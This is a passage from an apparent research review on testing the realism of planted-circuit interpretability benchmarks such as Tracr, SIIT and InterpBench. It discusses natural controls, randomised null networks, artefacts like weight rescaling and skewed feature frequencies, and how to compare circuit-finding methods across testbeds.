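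Eilertsen and colleagues summarised each type of weight in each layer by 16 numbers, such as the mean, variance and percentiles. A linear classifier given these summaries was almost as accurate as a deep network given all the weights, especially at identifying a network's dataset, optimiser and activation function. Deep networks still recovered much of the information when given only 5,000 neighbouring weights, about 5% of a typical network.

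A classifier could therefore separate planted from natural models just by recognising different training settings. For instance, natural models trained with Adam's usual settings might be easy to distinguish from those of Anders and Garriga-Alonso, who lowered $\beta_2$. To avoid this, both groups need the same optimiser settings, initialisation and number of training steps.

An accuracy near 50% is harder to interpret, because it may mean only that the classifier is weak. *MLDS* (2021) describes classifiers that identified which of 100 sources had generated a network's training data, with 1,000 example networks per source. From the same weights, a neural network was right 46% of the time, naive Bayes 23%, a random forest 5% and a decision tree 3%, where guessing gives 1%. The decision tree's result alone might have suggested that the weights contained almost no trace of the data. With five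 sources, the same four methods reached 87% to 100%.

Han and colleagues describe newer classifiers whose output does not depend on the order of a network's neurons, which should let them learn from fewer models.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a classifier can tell planted-circuit models from naturally trained ones. Counting zeros would be enough to identify Tracr models, but it is unknown whether a classifier could identify SIIT models. Planted-circuit models could be useful benchmarks even if a classifier identified them accurately, because it might rely on a detail that has no effect on interpretability methods. The features the classifier uses would be possible artefacts to test.

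### Natural models as controls

A natural control has the same architecture and task as the planted model but no planted circuit. Training several controls from different random initializations shows how much natural models differ from each other, so a researcher can judge whether the planted model differs by more.

If a planted model were no different from 19 natural controls, it would have a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of having the highest value of a chosen statistic. With three controls the chance would be 1 in 4, so exceeding all of them would be weak evidence that the planted model is different. Sheng and Fu trained three networks at each level of weight sparsity, which is enough to notice large differences but not to establish small ones.

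Gupta and colleagues trained natural networks as controls for their realism check, but did not report how much two natural networks differ from each other on that check. The controls also need to train for as long as the planted models, because weight norms can keep growing after a network reaches perfect accuracy.

Controls of the same size and task can only show that a planted model is realistic for a tiny network trained on one algorithmic task. Adding language models of the same size as further controls would help separate the effect of the planted circuit from that of the narrow task.

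### Random networks as null cases

A realism check should reject networks that have learned nothing, because a check that accepts them isn't measuring learned computation. One way to make such a network is to replace each trained matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another is to shuffle the entries within each matrix, which leaves the histogram of its weights unchanged. The test for heavy-tailed spectra uses the same shuffle.

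Interpretability methods can fail to distinguish trained networks from randomised ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each model. A language model then explained and scored a sample of the features.

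In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, but in the smallest, features from randomised versions scored lower. Scores fell to about chance when Heap and colleagues replaced every token's input vector with fresh random noise, so the features probably came from the text, like the sentiment signal in BERT with random weights. A feature that responds to one particular word is easy to explain even if the network has learned nothing about that word.

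The randomised networks also show that matching weight statistics can be misleading. Networks with the trained model's mean and variance in each matrix had no learned computation, yet on several measures of autoencoder quality they were closer to the trained model than its own untrained starting point was. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights is responsible.

How widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens did separate trained models from randomised ones in Heap and colleagues' study. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as would happen if features became more abstract, while features in randomised models stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens at every depth. A similar measure could be useful for testing planted-circuit models, though most of them have only a few layers and very small vocabularies.

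A null case can also randomise the method instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts frozen at random values or forced to stay close to them. These autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for precise editing of the model's knowledge.

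Researchers have used null cases on planted-circuit models mainly to test methods. *MIB* includes circuits with random scores, averaged over three random seeds, and Masiak and colleagues compared their planted adapters with control models trained without the restriction. No one has published an equivalent of Heap and colleagues' randomised networks for InterpBench. Running a circuit search on shuffled InterpBench models would show how often the search returns a circuit when the planted one no longer exists.

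### Adding and removing artefacts

An artefact matters to a benchmark only if it changes how well methods perform. The direct test is to change one artefact, keep everything else fixed and rerun the methods.

The closest experiment on natural models is *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026), which multiplied an attention head's query weights by a positive number and divided its key weights by the same number, using different numbers for different heads. After checking that the outputs had not changed, Kim ranked the heads by the size of their weight gradients, which some pruning methods treat as a measure of importance. In 66 tests on text classifiers, the top three heads before and after rescaling had a median of only one head in common.

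Kim used the ranking to remove 22 heads from each of two copies of a classifier, based on the language model ELECTRA, that judges whether film reviews are positive. The copies made identical predictions before pruning, but four of the heads chosen in each were different. After pruning, one copy was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, which is about chance. Kim also proved that suitable scale factors can produce any ranking of the heads, as long as no head's gradient is zero. Ranking heads by how much the output changes when they are switched off selected the same heads in both copies.

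Natural models have only mild imbalances of this kind. In the eight public models Kim examined, scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077 balanced the paired matrices. A written network with much larger imbalances could therefore make a gradient-based method look worse than it would on natural models, or better if the large gradients fell on the planted circuit.

Rescaling should not affect the circuit searches that benchmarks usually compare. Edge attribution patching uses component outputs and the gradients at component inputs, and rescaling inside a head changes neither. Scores that multiply a neuron's activation by its gradient are also unaffected, because the two scale factors cancel.

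Korznikov and colleagues provide an example of removing an artefact, although they planted features in synthetic data instead of a circuit in a network. They generated 100-dimensional vectors by adding up a few of 3,200 known directions, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder to find those directions. In the simpler version of the data, every feature was equally common. On this version, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of active features for each input, found 99.9% of the directions, while the other three found almost none.

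Korznikov and colleagues then let the features' frequencies vary widely, as they do in language models. The share of true features that TopK found fell to 43%, and the other three kinds found 7 to 9%, largely the most common ones. All four still reconstructed about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction quality did not reflect how many true features each had found. TopK did best on both versions, but its almost perfect score on the first depended on an unrealistic assumption about feature frequency.

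A similar experiment could test whether small gradients harm edge attribution patching on InterpBench, as Gupta and colleagues suspect. Dividing a model's logits by 5 would not change its answers. For an input where the right answer's logit leads by 10, it would make the slope of the loss with respect to the original lead about 500 times larger. On tasks with only two possible answers, this would multiply the scores of all connections on a given input by the same factor, so it could change the final ranking only by changing how much each input counts in the average. If edge attribution patching still did badly on such tasks, the slope of the loss would be an unlikely explanation.

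Existing comparisons, such as the one between Tracr and SIIT models, change several things at once. Sheng and Fu's comparison of dense and weight-sparse transformers comes closer to testing the effect of adding zeros to a natural model, but they imposed the zeros during training, so the two versions may have learned different circuits.

### Comparing methods across testbeds

Different ways of planting circuits leave different artefacts. A method that ranks first on all of Tracr models, SIIT models, circuits written into existing models and natural models probably does not depend on any one artefact. It could still depend on something the models share, such as having a small circuit for a single task.

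Geng and colleagues compared four methods. Two unrelated rankings of four methods have a 1 in 24 chance of being identical, so even perfect agreement would be modest evidence.

Results also vary between tasks within a testbed. Geng and colleagues compared reference circuits with altered ones and measured how often mean ablation ranked the worse circuit above the better one. The rate ranged from 0% to 15.6% across the ten InterpBench tasks, and from 1.7% for year ranges to 33.9% for name completion across the four natural tasks. A comparison using one task from each testbed could therefore have found a higher rate in either testbed.

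Moving a method between testbeds can also change what it has to find. InterpBench defines its circuits by components, while Geng and colleagues scored circuits by connections. Copying only the connections listed in the planted circuit could have left out signals that its components normally pass on, so Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each planted component. They used only tasks where the converted circuit gave the same outputs as the original under all three kinds of ablation. Otherwise, a method could lose points for including connections that the circuit uses.
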